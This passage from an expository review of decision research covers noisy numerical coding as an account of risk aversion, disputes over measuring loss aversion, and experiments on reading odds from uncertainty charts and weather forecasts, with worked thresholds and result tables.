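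Khaw and colleagues tested this by comparing two models of the choices. One used a single curve with two parameters for all six sure amounts, and the other used a separate curve for each amount, with 12 parameters in all. They fitted both models to three-quarters of the data and tested them on the remaining quarter, using each quarter in turn as the test. They then calculated a Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds in favour of one model over the other.

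When Khaw and colleagues pooled the students' choices, the Bayes factor was more than 400,000 in favour of the single curve. The separate curves predicted the test data slightly better, but not by enough to justify their ten extra parameters. When the researchers fitted each student individually, the factor rose above 10^674, almost entirely because the separate curves predicted new choices so badly. Twelve parameters per student were too many for the data, so this larger factor is poor evidence that scale invariance holds exactly.

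There were some departures from this pattern. The curve for $31.40 was flatter than the others, although it was based on fewer than half as many trials. Khaw and colleagues suggest that students may have expected prizes above $50 to be rarer than the model assumes, and so underestimated them.

One student, subject 9, did not fit at all. This student usually took the gamble when the sure amount was $5.55 or $7.85, even at some prizes too small to justify it. At $11.10 and above, the student usually declined gambles that were better than fair, and at $22.20 declined every one. Khaw and colleagues suggest that the student may have been sceptical about large payments, or may have needed the money enough for its marginal utility to fall noticeably. Without subject 9, the Bayes factor for the pooled data rises to more than 650 million.

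The noisy-coding model also fitted better than standard models in which people apply a power function to the money and then add a random error to the resulting utility, with a Bayes factor of more than 10^26 over the best of them. In such models, people should become more consistent at higher stakes because errors of a fixed size matter less as the sums grow. The students did not become more consistent.

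Alternatively, a person's utility function may vary from trial to trial, but she always chooses correctly by the one she has at the time. This can produce scale invariance, but it implies that nobody would ever choose a 58% chance of a sum over the same sum for certain. Students chose the gamble on 50 of 1,044 such trials.

The experiment could not rule out every version of salience theory, in which people give extra weight to the outcome that contrasts most with the other option. Khaw and colleagues show that one version, with suitable assumptions about noise, predicts exactly the same choices as their own theory. They suggest that experiments with a wider range of gambles could distinguish the two.

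### Evidence that noise affects caution

If noise causes the caution, people with noisier impressions should be both less consistent and more cautious. Khaw and colleagues found this pattern among the 19 students other than subject 9. Those who responded less to changes in the ratio of the prize to the sure amount also tended to require a higher ratio to take the gamble. Random guessing on some trials would not explain this pattern, because guessing flattens the choice curve without changing where it crosses 50%.

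Even so, the researchers inferred noise and caution from the same choices. Barretto-García, Woodford and colleagues therefore measured numerical precision separately in *Individual risk attitudes arise from noise in neurocognitive magnitude representations* (2023). In a brain scanner, 64 people judged which of two clouds contained more coins. They later chose between sure payments and gambles. Their choices were again close to scale-invariant, and people with more precise representations of number in the parietal cortex were more consistent and less risk-averse.

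In half of the gambling trials, the experimenters showed the payoffs as clouds of coins instead of numerals. Participants were more risk-averse with the clouds, although the amounts covered the same range. This is stronger causal evidence than the differences between people, because the experimenters controlled the format. A fixed utility function for money does not explain the effect of format.

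Cary Frydman and Lawrence Jin changed the range of payoffs instead. According to Khaw and colleagues, their experiment had two blocks of trials, with amounts more tightly clustered in one of them. Choice curves were steeper in the block with the narrower range, which means people distinguished better between offers. Frydman and Jin attribute this to efficient coding, the idea that the brain devotes its limited precision to the values it expects to encounter.

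Khaw and colleagues can account for the result by making ν proportional to σ. β then stays constant, because it depends only on the ratio of ν to σ. A narrower range of offers should therefore make people more consistent without making them less cautious.

Other experimenters have tried to increase noise by giving people a second task, such as remembering a list of letters, while they choose. Several found that this made choices more risk-averse. But Sebastian Olschewski and colleagues found that it mainly made choices more random, with only a small and statistically insignificant increase in risk aversion. Khaw and colleagues reply that this result depends on a model of choice that fitted their own data less well.

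Noisier perception can make people more or less cautious, depending on which amounts become noisier and what the person expects. In *Risk preferences causally rely on parietal magnitude representations*, researchers used magnetic stimulation to disrupt the brain's processing of numbers. Participants perceived small amounts less precisely and as larger than they were, and they took more risks. *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference* reports a related effect, in which participants who saw options one after another judged the same option to be larger or smaller depending on its place in the sequence. These results support a role for imprecise perception, but they also show that the simple model, which assumes equal noise for both amounts, does not cover every case.

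### Bids for lotteries

Scale invariance failed when Khaw, Li and Woodford instead asked people to state the most they would pay for a lottery, in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022). The participants were 28 Columbia students. The prizes ranged from $5.55 to $22.20 and the chances of winning from 5% to 95%. Some lotteries involved losses, and for these the students said how much they would pay to avoid the lottery. Each student saw every lottery in their set eight times.

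At the end, the experimenters selected one trial at random and compared the student's bid with a random bid from the computer. This auction gives a risk-neutral person a reason to bid exactly the expected value, because her bid affects whether she buys the lottery but not the price.

Students generally bid more than the expected value for a 5% or 10% chance of a gain, and less than the expected value when the chance was 30% or higher. With losses, they paid more than the expected loss to avoid small chances and less than the expected loss to avoid larger ones. Whether they were risk-averse or risk-seeking therefore depended on the lottery, a pattern that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had reported in 1992.

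Bids also fell relative to expected value as the prize grew. At a 20% chance of winning, students overbid for small prizes and underbid for large ones. The effect was clearest at low probabilities. The best-fitting model included an effect of prize size only for chances below 30%, and the data favoured it over one with no such effect by about 50 to 1.

Khaw and colleagues argue that the same logarithmic noise can explain both experiments' results. In the earlier experiment, the prize and the sure amount rose together, so a person's estimates of both grew by the same factor and the comparison between them did not change. In the bidding task, only the prize rose. Her estimate of the prize, and therefore her bid, grew less than proportionally because she adjusted the estimate towards the middle of the range. Bidding also required her to judge what each possible bid was worth, which added another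 source of error.

The same kind of adjustment can apply to stated probabilities. A person with an imprecise sense of the odds will tend to treat a small chance as larger than it is and a large chance as smaller. This could explain why the students overbid for unlikely gains and underbid for likely ones. It would also apply to deterministic mirrors, which are riskless payments described like lotteries. Khaw and colleagues note that Ryan Oprea found similar valuations for these.

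In the $10 task, the prize and the cost are the same on every trial, so noise in the probabilities matters more than noise in the amounts. Suppose Ruth judges a 50% chance correctly, but her estimates of other chances are 39% closer to 50% on the log-odds scale than the stated figures. She will treat a stated 80% as 70%, so her threshold will be 80% even if she is risk-neutral and reads the screen correctly.

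### Bets that mix gains and losses

The Columbia students could not lose money in the first experiment, so it does not directly measure loss aversion. Researchers usually measure loss aversion by offering a person a gamble with an even chance of gaining G or losing L, which the person can accept or reject. Someone who gives losses λ times as much weight as gains accepts when G is larger than λL, so λ is 1 for a risk-neutral person and greater than 1 for a loss-averse one.

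In *The Neural Basis of Loss Aversion in Decision-Making Under Risk*, Tom, Fox and colleagues (2007) offered 16 people gambles that paired each of 16 gains, from $10 to $40 in steps of $2, with each of 16 losses, from $5 to $20 in steps of $1. They fitted a logistic curve to the choices, with separate coefficients for the gain and the loss, and divided the loss coefficient by the gain coefficient to estimate loss aversion (λ). The median λ was 1.93, so a typical participant needed a gain nearly twice as large as the loss to accept a gamble. Activity in several brain regions rose with the possible gain and fell more steeply with the possible loss.

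The choice of bets makes this estimate hard to interpret. Of the 256 bets, 220 had a positive expected value, 6 were exactly fair and 30 were unfavourable, so a risk-neutral participant would have rejected only those 30. Because each amount in the list of gains was twice the corresponding amount in the list of losses, a participant who accepted the better half of the bets would have had a λ of 2, very close to the median. People who expect an experiment to include roughly as many offers worth rejecting as accepting could behave this way without being loss-averse.

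Eyal Ert and Ido Erev (2013) raised a similar objection in *On the Descriptive Value of Loss Aversion in Decisions Under Risk*. They identified six features of experiments that make people more likely to behave as loss aversion predicts. One is including very attractive gambles, which make moderately good ones look poor by contrast. Another is presenting the safe option as the status quo, as happens when people accept or reject a bet instead of choosing between two options. Long experiments without feedback, in which expected values are hard to calculate, also encourage this behaviour. Ert and Erev do not deny that people often reject favourable bets, but doubt that a general tendency to give losses more weight is the reason.

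Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart (2015) tested the effect of range directly in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*. They hypothesized that people judge an amount by its rank among similar amounts they have seen. If losses are spread evenly up to $20 and gains up to $40, a $10 loss is larger than about half of the losses, but a $10 gain is larger than only about a quarter of the gains, so the loss should seem more important. When they varied the ranges, they found the usual loss aversion when gains had the wider range, none when the ranges were equal, and the reverse when losses had the wider range.

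Noisy coding does not easily explain these results. In Khaw and colleagues' model, loss aversion can arise if people expect losses to be larger or more variable than gains. In Tom and colleagues' experiment, gains were twice as large as losses and varied by the same proportion. Under the model, a participant who had learned these ranges would adjust gains upwards relative to losses and accept some slightly unfavourable bets. The model could explain a λ near 2 only if participants brought different expectations from outside the experiment or encoded losses differently from gains.

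Quentin André and Bart de Langhe (2021) objected to Walasek and Stewart's conclusion because people in the different conditions had faced different bets, which can change an estimate of λ even if their attitude to losses is the same. When they compared only the bets shared by all conditions, they found no evidence that loss aversion had disappeared or reversed. Walasek, Timothy Mullett and Stewart replied that the range of gains and losses did affect whether people accepted mixed bets, but they agreed that estimates of λ are not a reliable measure of loss aversion.

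## An experiment in which people read the odds from charts

In the experiments described so far, people usually saw the odds as numbers. In everyday life they often have to judge the odds from evidence such as a graph, and they can misread it before they consider any risk. Kale and colleagues studied this problem with a fantasy-sports game in which participants decided whether a new player was worth the price. Each chart compared the points a team might score with and without that player.

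In each round, the team could win an award worth $3.17M in game money. Its chance of winning was 50% without the new player. Paying $1M for the player raised that chance by an amount that participants had to judge from the chart.

| | Team wins the award | Team does not win |
|---|---|---|
| Participant pays for the player | +$2.17M | −$1M |
| Participant keeps the old team | +$3.17M | $0 |

### The threshold in two units

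A risk-neutral participant pays if the chance of winning with the new player is above

0.5 + 1/3.17 = 0.815, or 81.5%.

At exactly that chance, both choices have an expected value of about $1.59M.

Kale and colleagues describe the new player's effect by the probability of superiority, which is the chance that the team would score more points with the player than without. They give the threshold as 74% on this measure. The probability of superiority differs from the chance of winning the award, which depends on whether the team reaches 100 points.

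The two figures describe the same player. Suppose the team's score without the player has a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation s. With the player, the mean rises to 100 + d and the standard deviation stays the same. The chance of reaching 100 points is then

P(win with player) = Φ(d/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. To find the probability of superiority, subtract one score from the other. If the scores are independent, the difference has mean d and standard deviation √2 × s, so

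P(superiority) = Φ(d/(√2 × s)).

For an 81.5% chance of winning, d/s must be about 0.90. Dividing by √2 gives about 0.635, so the probability of superiority is Φ(0.635), or 74%. It is lower than the chance of winning because the score with the player has to exceed another variable score instead of a fixed target of 100.

The award's unusual value comes from this calculation. Kale and colleagues set the threshold at an effect of 0.9 standard deviations because a recent survey had found that to be the average effect size in experimental psychology.

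### The charts

The new players had eight levels of effectiveness, with probabilities of superiority from 55% to 95% and corresponding chances of winning from 57% to 99%. Four levels were below the threshold and four above it, and Kale and colleagues spaced each group of four evenly in log odds.

Each level appeared with two amounts of spread in the scores. The standard deviation of the difference between the two scores was 5 points in the low-variance charts and 15 points in the high-variance charts. All the charts used the same horizontal axis, so the same effect looked very different at the two levels of variance:

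| Probability of superiority | Chance of winning with the player | Benchmark | Gap between means, low variance | Gap between means, high variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | decline | 0.6 points | 1.9 points |
| 72% | 80% | decline | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| 74% | 81.5% | indifferent | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 99% | pay | 8.2 | 24.7 |

A player who raises the average score by 8.2 points makes the award almost certain when variance is low, but one who raises it by 8.7 points is not quite worth the money when variance is high. Anyone who judges only by the distance between the two distributions will therefore prefer the worse player.

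Each participant saw one of four types of chart:

- Intervals were horizontal lines covering 95% of the possible scores.
- Hypothetical outcome plots (HOPs) were animations that showed one possible pair of scores at a time, at 2.5 frames a second, and repeated after 20 frames.
- Density plots were smooth curves, higher where a score was more likely.
- Quantile dotplots were stacks of 20 dots, each representing a 5% chance.

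The charts also marked the score needed to win, so a participant looking at a dotplot could estimate the chance of winning by counting the dots beyond the mark. Under the benchmark, the participant should pay if at least 17 of the 20 dots are beyond the mark.

Kale and colleagues tested whether drawing attention to the average makes people neglect uncertainty. Each participant completed one block of rounds with a vertical line at the mean of each distribution and another block without these lines. About half saw the lines in the first block and the rest in the second.

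Each block contained 16 regular rounds, covering all eight effects at both variances in random order, and one attention check. In each round, participants estimated the probability of superiority as a number of times out of 100 and then decided whether to pay. A computer simulated the result, which depended partly on luck, and showed participants how their account had changed.

Kale and colleagues recruited 879 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Only 643 passed both attention checks, one using a player who made no difference and the other a player who was almost certain to improve the score. The researchers excluded another 21, mostly for giving only one or two different estimates throughout. They analysed the remaining 622, about 71% of the original sample, so the results describe people who paid at least some attention.

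### From choices to a threshold and a measure of sensitivity

Kale and colleagues measured the evidence in favour of paying as the log odds of winning with the player minus the log odds at the threshold:

evidence = log[p/(1 − p)] − log[0.815/0.185].

They then fitted a logistic regression, which in its simplest form is

log[P(pay)/(1 − P(pay))] = a + b × evidence.

At the indifference point, or PSE, the left side is zero, so the PSE is −a/b. The JND is again about 1.1/b.

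Suppose a participant's choices give a = 1.2 and b = 2.2. The PSE is −0.55 and the JND is 0.50. In terms of probabilities, this participant pays half the time when the chance of winning is 72%, and three-quarters of the time when it is 81%. At the 81.5% benchmark, the participant pays 77% of the time instead of half.

The full regression allowed a and b to vary with the chart type, the variance, the mean lines, the order of the blocks and the amount of practice. It also allowed for differences between participants. The averages below come from this model.

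### What participants chose

The average participant was close to the benchmark at low variance but much too willing to pay at high variance. Adding mean lines moved the average participant slightly further from the benchmark at both levels.

| Variance | Mean lines | Average departure from the benchmark | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | no | +0.6 percentage points | 82.1% |
| Low | yes | +2.3 | 83.8% |
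| High | no | −9.5 | 72.0% |
| High | yes | −11.6 | 69.9% |

At low variance, people's choices were good on average but differed between charts. Without mean lines, people who saw dotplots paid too readily, while those who saw intervals or HOPs were too reluctant to pay. Density plots produced almost no bias. At high variance, people paid too readily with all four types of chart, although density plots and intervals without mean lines produced the least bias.

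Kale (2022), in *Cognitive Mechanisms for Reasoning with Uncertainty Visualizations*, reports the mean-line effects in log odds. On average, the lines raised the PSE by 0.15 at low variance (uncertainty interval 0.03 to 0.28) and lowered it by 0.11 at high variance (0.04 to 0.18). For individual chart types, the effect was clear only for dotplots at low variance and interval charts at high variance. With low-variance dotplots, the lines improved decisions by offsetting an existing tendency to pay too readily.

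The type of chart made little difference to sensitivity. Dotplots with mean lines gave the smallest JND and HOPs the largest, but they differed by only about one percentage point in the chance of winning. Variance had a larger effect, and participants were better at telling good offers from bad ones when variance was high. Kale and colleagues suggest that the high-variance charts made better use of the screen space.

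Participants with smaller JNDs tended to have PSEs closer to the benchmark. Kale and colleagues connect this pattern with Khaw, Li and Woodford's research on imprecise number sense. But part of the relationship could be arithmetical, because the formulas for the PSE and the JND both divide by the slope b. If two people have the same a but one has half the other's slope, that person's PSE will be twice as far from zero and their JND will be twice as large.

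At high variance, participants were more sensitive to the evidence but further from the benchmark, which also does not fit a simple link between imprecision and bias.

### Judging by distance

At the end of each block, Kale and colleagues asked participants how they had used the charts. They classified the answers of 442 people and left out the other 180, whose answers mentioned no visual feature. A person could report more than one strategy.

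| Reported strategy | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Looked at the distance between distributions, without mentioning their spread | 62% |
| Looked at how much of a distribution lay beyond the score needed to win | 36% |
| Switched between strategies | 29% |
| Judged distance relative to spread | 8% |
| Looked at how far the distributions overlapped | 7% |
| Counted how often the two scores changed order | 16% of those who saw HOPs |

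Judging by distance alone would produce the observed pattern of bias. For example, a participant who pays whenever the new player seems to add more than 5 points is in effect using a threshold of 92% at low variance, which is too cautious, and 68% at high variance, which is too eager.

The average participant was less extreme. Without mean lines, the implied thresholds were 82.1% at low variance and 72.0% at high variance, which correspond to gaps of about 3.3 and 6.2 points. The high-variance gap would have equaled the low-variance gap if people had ignored the spread completely, and would have been three times as large if they had fully allowed for it. It was about 1.9 times as large. Most people may have partly allowed for the spread, or some may have ignored it while others read the chance of winning directly from the chart.

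Reliance on distance would also explain why mean lines had opposite effects at the two variances. The lines draw attention to the gap between the means, which looks small when variance is low and large when variance is high. The lines' effects may have been small because many people were already comparing positions without them. Of the 67 people who had the lines in the first block and reported using them, 44 tried to estimate the means by eye after the lines disappeared.

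These reports cover only what people noticed about their own reasoning and chose to write down. In a pilot study, Kale and colleagues tried to infer strategies from the responses, using a statistical model that mixed several strategies. They could not fit the model because different strategies would produce similar responses.

### Why the shift need not be a risk preference

The average threshold was 72% with the high-variance charts and close to risk-neutral with the low-variance charts. A researcher who had used only the high-variance charts might have concluded that participants had an unusual attitude to risk.

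But the payoffs and the eight chances of winning were the same at both variances. The same people made both sets of choices, and the charts appeared in random order. Someone who read the probabilities correctly and cared only about the money would have had the same threshold at both variances, whatever their attitude to risk. The shift of about 10 percentage points must therefore come mainly from how people read or used the charts.

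The same argument applies to other explanations that depend only on payoffs and probabilities. Loss aversion or a tendency to overweight or underweight known probabilities could move a person's threshold away from 81.5%, but either would move it equally at both variances.

This does not show that participants were risk-neutral. At low variance, a reluctance to risk the $1M could have cancelled out a tendency to overestimate the player's effect. At high variance, the two could have combined to produce 72% even if neither would have alone. The experiment is better evidence about what caused the difference between the two thresholds than about what caused either one. Kale and colleagues call the PSEs measures of risk preference when they discuss the study's limits, but their variance result is a reason to be cautious about that interpretation.

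In a related experiment, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) also found that the form of a chart can change what people will pay. *Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty* compared confidence intervals, which show uncertainty about an average, with prediction intervals, which show how much individual outcomes vary. Participants who saw confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it. Rescaling the axis reduced the overestimation.

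Wording may also matter. In their pilot studies, Kale and colleagues found that people were more willing to pay for the new player when the description was about the player making a gain more certain, rather than about losing awards.

### Estimating an effect and acting on it

Participants underestimated the probability of superiority with every type of chart. Without mean lines, their average error was 8.6 percentage points for dotplots, 12.4 for density plots, 14.0 for HOPs and 14.8 for intervals. Adding mean lines changed the error by at most about 1.5 points in any comparison Kale and colleagues report.

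To measure this bias, Kale and colleagues fitted a line relating the log odds of each person's estimates to the log odds of the correct answers. A slope of 1 means the estimates rise as fast as the true values, and a slope below 1 means people underestimate the differences. For example, a person with a slope of one half and no other bias would report a true 95% as 81%. Their average error over the range used in the experiment would be about 10 percentage points, similar to participants' actual errors.

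If such a person based decisions on these estimates, they would pay in only about a quarter of the regular rounds, instead of half. They would report a probability of superiority of 74% only when the true figure was about 89%, which corresponds to a 96% chance of winning. Yet the average participant's threshold was between 70% and 84%, depending on the chart. Many people who estimated effects badly still made decisions close to the benchmark.

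Dotplots gave the most accurate estimates, but Kale and colleagues conclude that density plots without mean lines probably support the best decisions across both levels of variance.

Kale and colleagues suggest that people may use different shortcuts when estimating an effect than when acting on it. They also mention Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's distinction between the probability a person perceives and the weight they give it in a decision. Participants may also have tried harder on the decisions, because their bonus depended on those and not on the estimates. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

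The two questions also involved different probabilities. The decision depended on the chance of reaching 100 points, and 36% of participants reported looking at the part of the distribution beyond that mark. The estimate required comparing two variable scores. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a later reanalysis, points out that this probability is harder to read from the charts. Asking participants directly about the chance of winning would have better tested whether people act on what they believe.

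A viewer can estimate the probability of superiority from HOPs just by counting how often the score with the player is higher. Only 19 of the 121 HOP viewers whose strategies the researchers classified reported doing this, and HOPs gave no clear advantage over intervals or density plots.

### The bonus and its floor

Each participant received $1 plus a bonus of 8 cents for every $1M above $150M in their final account. Kale and colleagues chose these values so that someone who guessed and was unlucky would get no bonus, while someone who responded optimally would be sure to get one.

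Wu and colleagues report that accounts started at $108M, so a participant had to add more than $42M to earn anything. A participant who never pays would win $3.17M in half of the rounds on average. After 34 rounds, including the two attention checks, that participant's balance would average $161.9M, with a standard deviation of $9.2M.

A participant who never pays would need 14 wins to earn a bonus. Thirteen wins would leave the account at $149.2M, just below the cutoff, and fourteen would bring it to $152.4M. The chance of 13 or fewer wins in 34 even bets is 11.5%. If the attention checks did not affect the account, there would be only 32 rounds and the chance would be 19%.

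Wu and colleagues treat the payment as proportional to the account because accounts are highly likely to exceed $150M. Someone who follows the benchmark throughout would miss the bonus only about 1% or 2% of the time, so the approximation is good for people who choose well but less accurate for those who do not.

A floor can reward risk-taking because it limits how much a participant can lose. Suppose a participant has exactly $150M and can accept an even chance of gaining or losing $10M. The gamble's expected value is zero in game money, but it offers an even chance of 80 cents or nothing in real money, for an expected value of 40 cents. A participant who wants to maximise real earnings should take it, and should even accept some gambles that lose game money on average.

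In the fantasy-sports game, the floor could change the best threshold as the final round approached. The table gives the final-round threshold that maximises the expected bonus.

| Account before the last round | Pay if the chance of winning is above |
|---|---|
| $147M | never pay |
| $149M | 93% |
| $150M | 73% |
| $151M or more | 81.5% |

At $147M, a win brings the account above the cutoff only if the participant has not spent $1M on the player. At $150M, the participant can pay more readily, because spending the $1M does not reduce the bonus.

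Declining is usually the riskier choice in this game, although only paying can reduce the account. Declining leaves an even chance of $3.17M or nothing, with a standard deviation of $1.59M. Paying at the 81.5% threshold has the same expected value but a standard deviation of $1.23M. A floor that rewards variable outcomes would therefore often encourage people to decline, so it does not convincingly explain the low threshold at high variance. It also cannot explain the difference between the variances, since both kinds of chart appeared throughout the game and counted towards the same account.

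The floor probably had little effect for most participants. For someone who never pays, it adds about 3.5 cents to an average bonus that would otherwise be about 95 cents. It would matter more to anyone close to the cutoff near the end, and participants could see both their account and the bonus after every round.

Other experiments show that people do respond to cutoffs and similar payment rules. In *Risk Taking of Executives under Different Incentive Contracts*, Lefebvre and Vieider (2013) asked 96 people to manage imaginary companies for 15 periods. In each period, they chose between two investments, and the more volatile one always had the lower expected value. Some managers received shares, which lose value when the company does. Others received stock options, which pay if the share price rises above a set level but cost the holder nothing if it falls.

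Managers with options took more risk than those with shares, mainly when the share price was below the level at which their options would pay. But managers with shares also took a lot of excessive risk, so the payment rule only partly explains it. *Do option-like incentives induce overvaluation?* reports a similar effect in laboratory markets, where traders with option-like payments took more risk and could increase their expected earnings by trading at inflated prices.

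In *Foraging in a non-foraging task*, Mochizuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2024) simulated people making 60 choices between a sure 10 points and a gamble. Risk neutrality always produced the highest average total. But when the simulated person had to reach a minimum total to survive, the best strategy became more risk-seeking as the minimum rose or the gambles got worse.

People have behaved similarly in experiments with real targets. Mochizuki and colleagues describe a study in which Kolling and colleagues let participants keep their winnings from eight choices only if the total reached a set amount. Participants took more risks when they were further from that amount. Diederich and colleagues also found more risky choices when participants needed more points, according to *Keep your budget together! Investigating determinants on risky decision-making about losses*.

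### Small and fixed incentives

The average participant earned $2.24 for 16 minutes. Using a threshold of 72% instead of 81.5% costs at most about $0.3M of game money in a round, or 2.4 cents of bonus. Kale and colleagues caution that people might respond differently if lives, careers or millions of real dollars were at stake. They expect the relative effects of the charts to carry over to decisions with similar payoffs, but did not test this.

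They also kept the award, the cost and the 50% starting chance the same throughout the main experiment, so that participants would not need to track changing incentives. In pilot studies, changing the incentives or the starting chance had little effect on how well the charts supported decisions. Kale and colleagues note earlier evidence that Mechanical Turk workers do not respond to changes in incentives, so the same changes might matter more to people recruited elsewhere.

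The good average at low variance is harder to interpret because the incentives were fixed. Half of the regular offers were above the benchmark and half below it, so a participant could match the average result by accepting the better half without considering the cost, as with the bets in Tom and colleagues' loss-aversion experiment. If the cost were $500,000, the benchmark would fall to 66%, and a participant who weighed the cost would pay for more players, while one who simply picked the better half would not.

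## Forecast experiments scored against a rational agent

The fantasy-sports game kept its costs and prizes fixed, so participants could do well without thinking much about them. An earlier experiment with weather forecasts varied the stakes from night to night. In *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information* (2006), Roulston, Bolton and colleagues asked 51 students at Pennsylvania State University to manage an imaginary company that keeps a city's roads free of ice. Each night, a student saw a forecast of the lowest temperature and decided whether to spend 1,000 tokens on salt. If the student did not salt the roads and the temperature fell below freezing, the city charged the company a penalty.

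Salting costs C whatever happens. Not salting costs the penalty, L, with probability p, so its expected cost is pL. A risk-neutral manager salts when p is above C/L. This threshold was 50% on Saturdays, when the penalty was 2,000 tokens, and 10% on Wednesdays, when it was 10,000.

Someone who paid for a new player in the fantasy-sports game still faced a risk. Salting removes the risk entirely, so a risk-averse manager will salt at lower probabilities than the benchmark requires.

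All the students saw a temperature forecast. One group knew that the average error was about 2°F, a second saw a separate standard error for each night, and a third saw both the standard error and the chance of freezing. The chance of freezing can be calculated from the forecast and its standard error. If the forecast is 34°F and the standard error is 2°F, the chance of a temperature below 32°F is about 16%. With a standard error of 4°F, it is about 31%. On a Friday, when the threshold was 25%, a risk-neutral manager would salt only in the second case.

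Students played three games of 30 nights each, and the experimenters paid them $1 for every 1,000 tokens left in one game drawn at random. The table gives averages per game.

| Information | Students | Expected profit (tokens) | Variance of profit (millions) | Actual profit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 17 | 14,180 | 46.4 | 14,530 |
| Forecast and standard error | 19 | 15,590 | 32.0 | 14,530 |
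| Forecast, standard error and chance of freezing | 15 | 15,840 | 33.8 | 14,690 |

Students who knew each night's uncertainty made choices with a higher expected profit and a lower variance. Under certain technical conditions, every risk-averse person prefers that combination, so the improvement does not depend on assuming students are risk-neutral. Showing students the chance of freezing as well as the standard error made no significant difference, but the groups were small and nobody saw the chance of freezing alone.

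Actual profits were almost the same in all three groups. Every student faced the same 90 temperatures, so a run of unusual weather affected whole groups instead of averaging out. In the third game, the best-informed group had the highest expected profit and the lowest actual profit. Roulston and colleagues therefore judged decisions by expected profit.

The decision was also easy on most nights. A manager who salted whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing would have departed from the benchmark on only 11 of the 90 nights, six of them in the first game, where the differences between groups were clearest.

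### Stated chances and direct advice

Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc used a similar task to study what happens when forecasts are less accurate (*Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, 2012). LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes three road-salting experiments in detail.

In the first experiment, 304 psychology students at the University of Washington decided whether to salt on each of 120 nights. Salting cost $1,000 in game money and the penalty for a freeze without salt was always $6,000, so the threshold for salting was a one-sixth (16.7%) chance of freezing. Everyone saw a temperature forecast. Some also saw the chance of freezing, either as a percentage or as a frequency, such as "20 out of 100 days like this". Others saw a computer system's advice, which was to salt whenever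 the chance was at least 17%. For half of the nights, LeClerc doubled the spread of possible temperatures around the forecast, which raised the average error from 3.3°F to 6.5°F.

The results below are for students who saw the more accurate forecasts first. The second column covers nights of both kinds, and the last two cover low-error nights close to the threshold.

| Forecast | Expected cost above the benchmark, per night | Salted at a 10–16% chance | Did not salt at a 17–23% chance |
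|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 10% | 65% |
| Temperature and frequency | $205 | 21% | 54% |
| Temperature and advice | $293 | 22% | 51% |
| Temperature only | $330 | 30% | 51% |

Students who saw a percentage or a frequency made better decisions overall than those who saw only the temperature. Their decisions also worsened less when the forecasts became less accurate. These advantages did not appear among students who started with the less accurate forecasts.

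Stating the chance of freezing did not help when that chance was just above the threshold. Students who saw a percentage avoided needless salting, but they also failed to salt on about two-thirds of the nights when the chance was between 17% and 23%. When LeClerc asked students about their strategies, the few who named a percentage cutoff gave an average of 31%. Only 2 of the 226 students who received no advice mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty.

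The second experiment tested whether students had ignored the advice because they did not know where it came from. LeClerc showed one group the full calculation, including the 17% threshold. These students still failed to salt on 48% of nights just above the threshold, compared with 52% for students who saw only the temperature. Their expected costs were not significantly lower either.

In the third experiment, some students saw both the advice and the chance of freezing. Their expected cost was $1,034 a night when the chance was given as a percentage and $1,054 when it was given as a frequency, compared with $1,121 for students who saw only the temperature. The improvement again came mainly from a drop in needless salting. When the chance of freezing was just above the threshold for salting, students who saw a percentage and a recommendation to salt chose not to 60% of the time.

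LeClerc suggests that people take more risks when every option involves a loss, and that they underestimate the chance of freezing because they rarely see it happen. The payment rule may also have contributed. Students received a bonus of $1 for every $1,000 above $24,000 in their final account, and nothing below that. Anyone who salted every night would finish with exactly $24,000 and earn no bonus.

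A student with $25,000 before the last night is guaranteed a bonus of zero by salting, but gets $1 by not salting unless the temperature falls to freezing. To maximise real earnings, the student should not salt, even if the chance of freezing is 50%. The bonus rule could therefore reward gambles that LeClerc scored as mistakes. It does not explain the differences between the groups, because they all had the same rule.

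On average, every group would have done better in game money by ignoring the forecasts and salting every night, at a cost of $1,000 a night. The average chance of freezing was about 25% on low-error nights and 36% on high-error nights, so someone who never looked at a forecast should always have salted. On low-error nights, the students in the table had an average expected cost of about $1,015 if they saw a percentage and $1,064 if they saw only the temperature. On high-error nights, the chance of freezing never fell below 26%, so salting was always right, yet the four groups' average expected costs ranged from $1,320 to $1,521.

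Joslyn and LeClerc's later review, *Decisions With Uncertainty*, distinguishes studies that measure people against a rational standard from studies that compare people who have uncertainty information to people who don't. Stated probabilities appear to help in the second kind of comparison. Comparing students to someone who always salts the roads shows how much the students could still have improved.

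### The rational baseline and benchmark

Wu and colleagues combine these comparisons by imagining a rational agent who does the same experiment as the participants. The agent knows how the researchers generate the problems, uses Bayes' rule to learn from any information given, and chooses the action with the highest expected score.

The rational baseline is the agent's expected score without any information about the current problem. The rational benchmark is its expected score after seeing the forecast or chart. The difference between them is the value of information, the most anyone could expect to gain by using the display.

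Wu and colleagues illustrate these measures with an imaginary salting experiment. The expected low temperature is always 5°C, but the standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees, each equally likely. A participant loses 100 points for not salting when it freezes, 10 points for salting when it does not, and none for a correct choice.

If the chance of freezing is p, the expected cost is 100p without salting and 10(1 − p) with salting.

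| Standard deviation | Chance of freezing | Expected cost of not salting | Expected cost of salting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.62% | 0.62 | 9.94 | do not salt |
| 3°C | 4.78% | 4.78 | 9.52 | do not salt |
| 4°C | 10.56% | 10.56 | 8.94 | salt |
| 5°C | 15.87% | 15.87 | 8.41 | salt |
| Average | 7.96% | 7.96 | 9.20 | |

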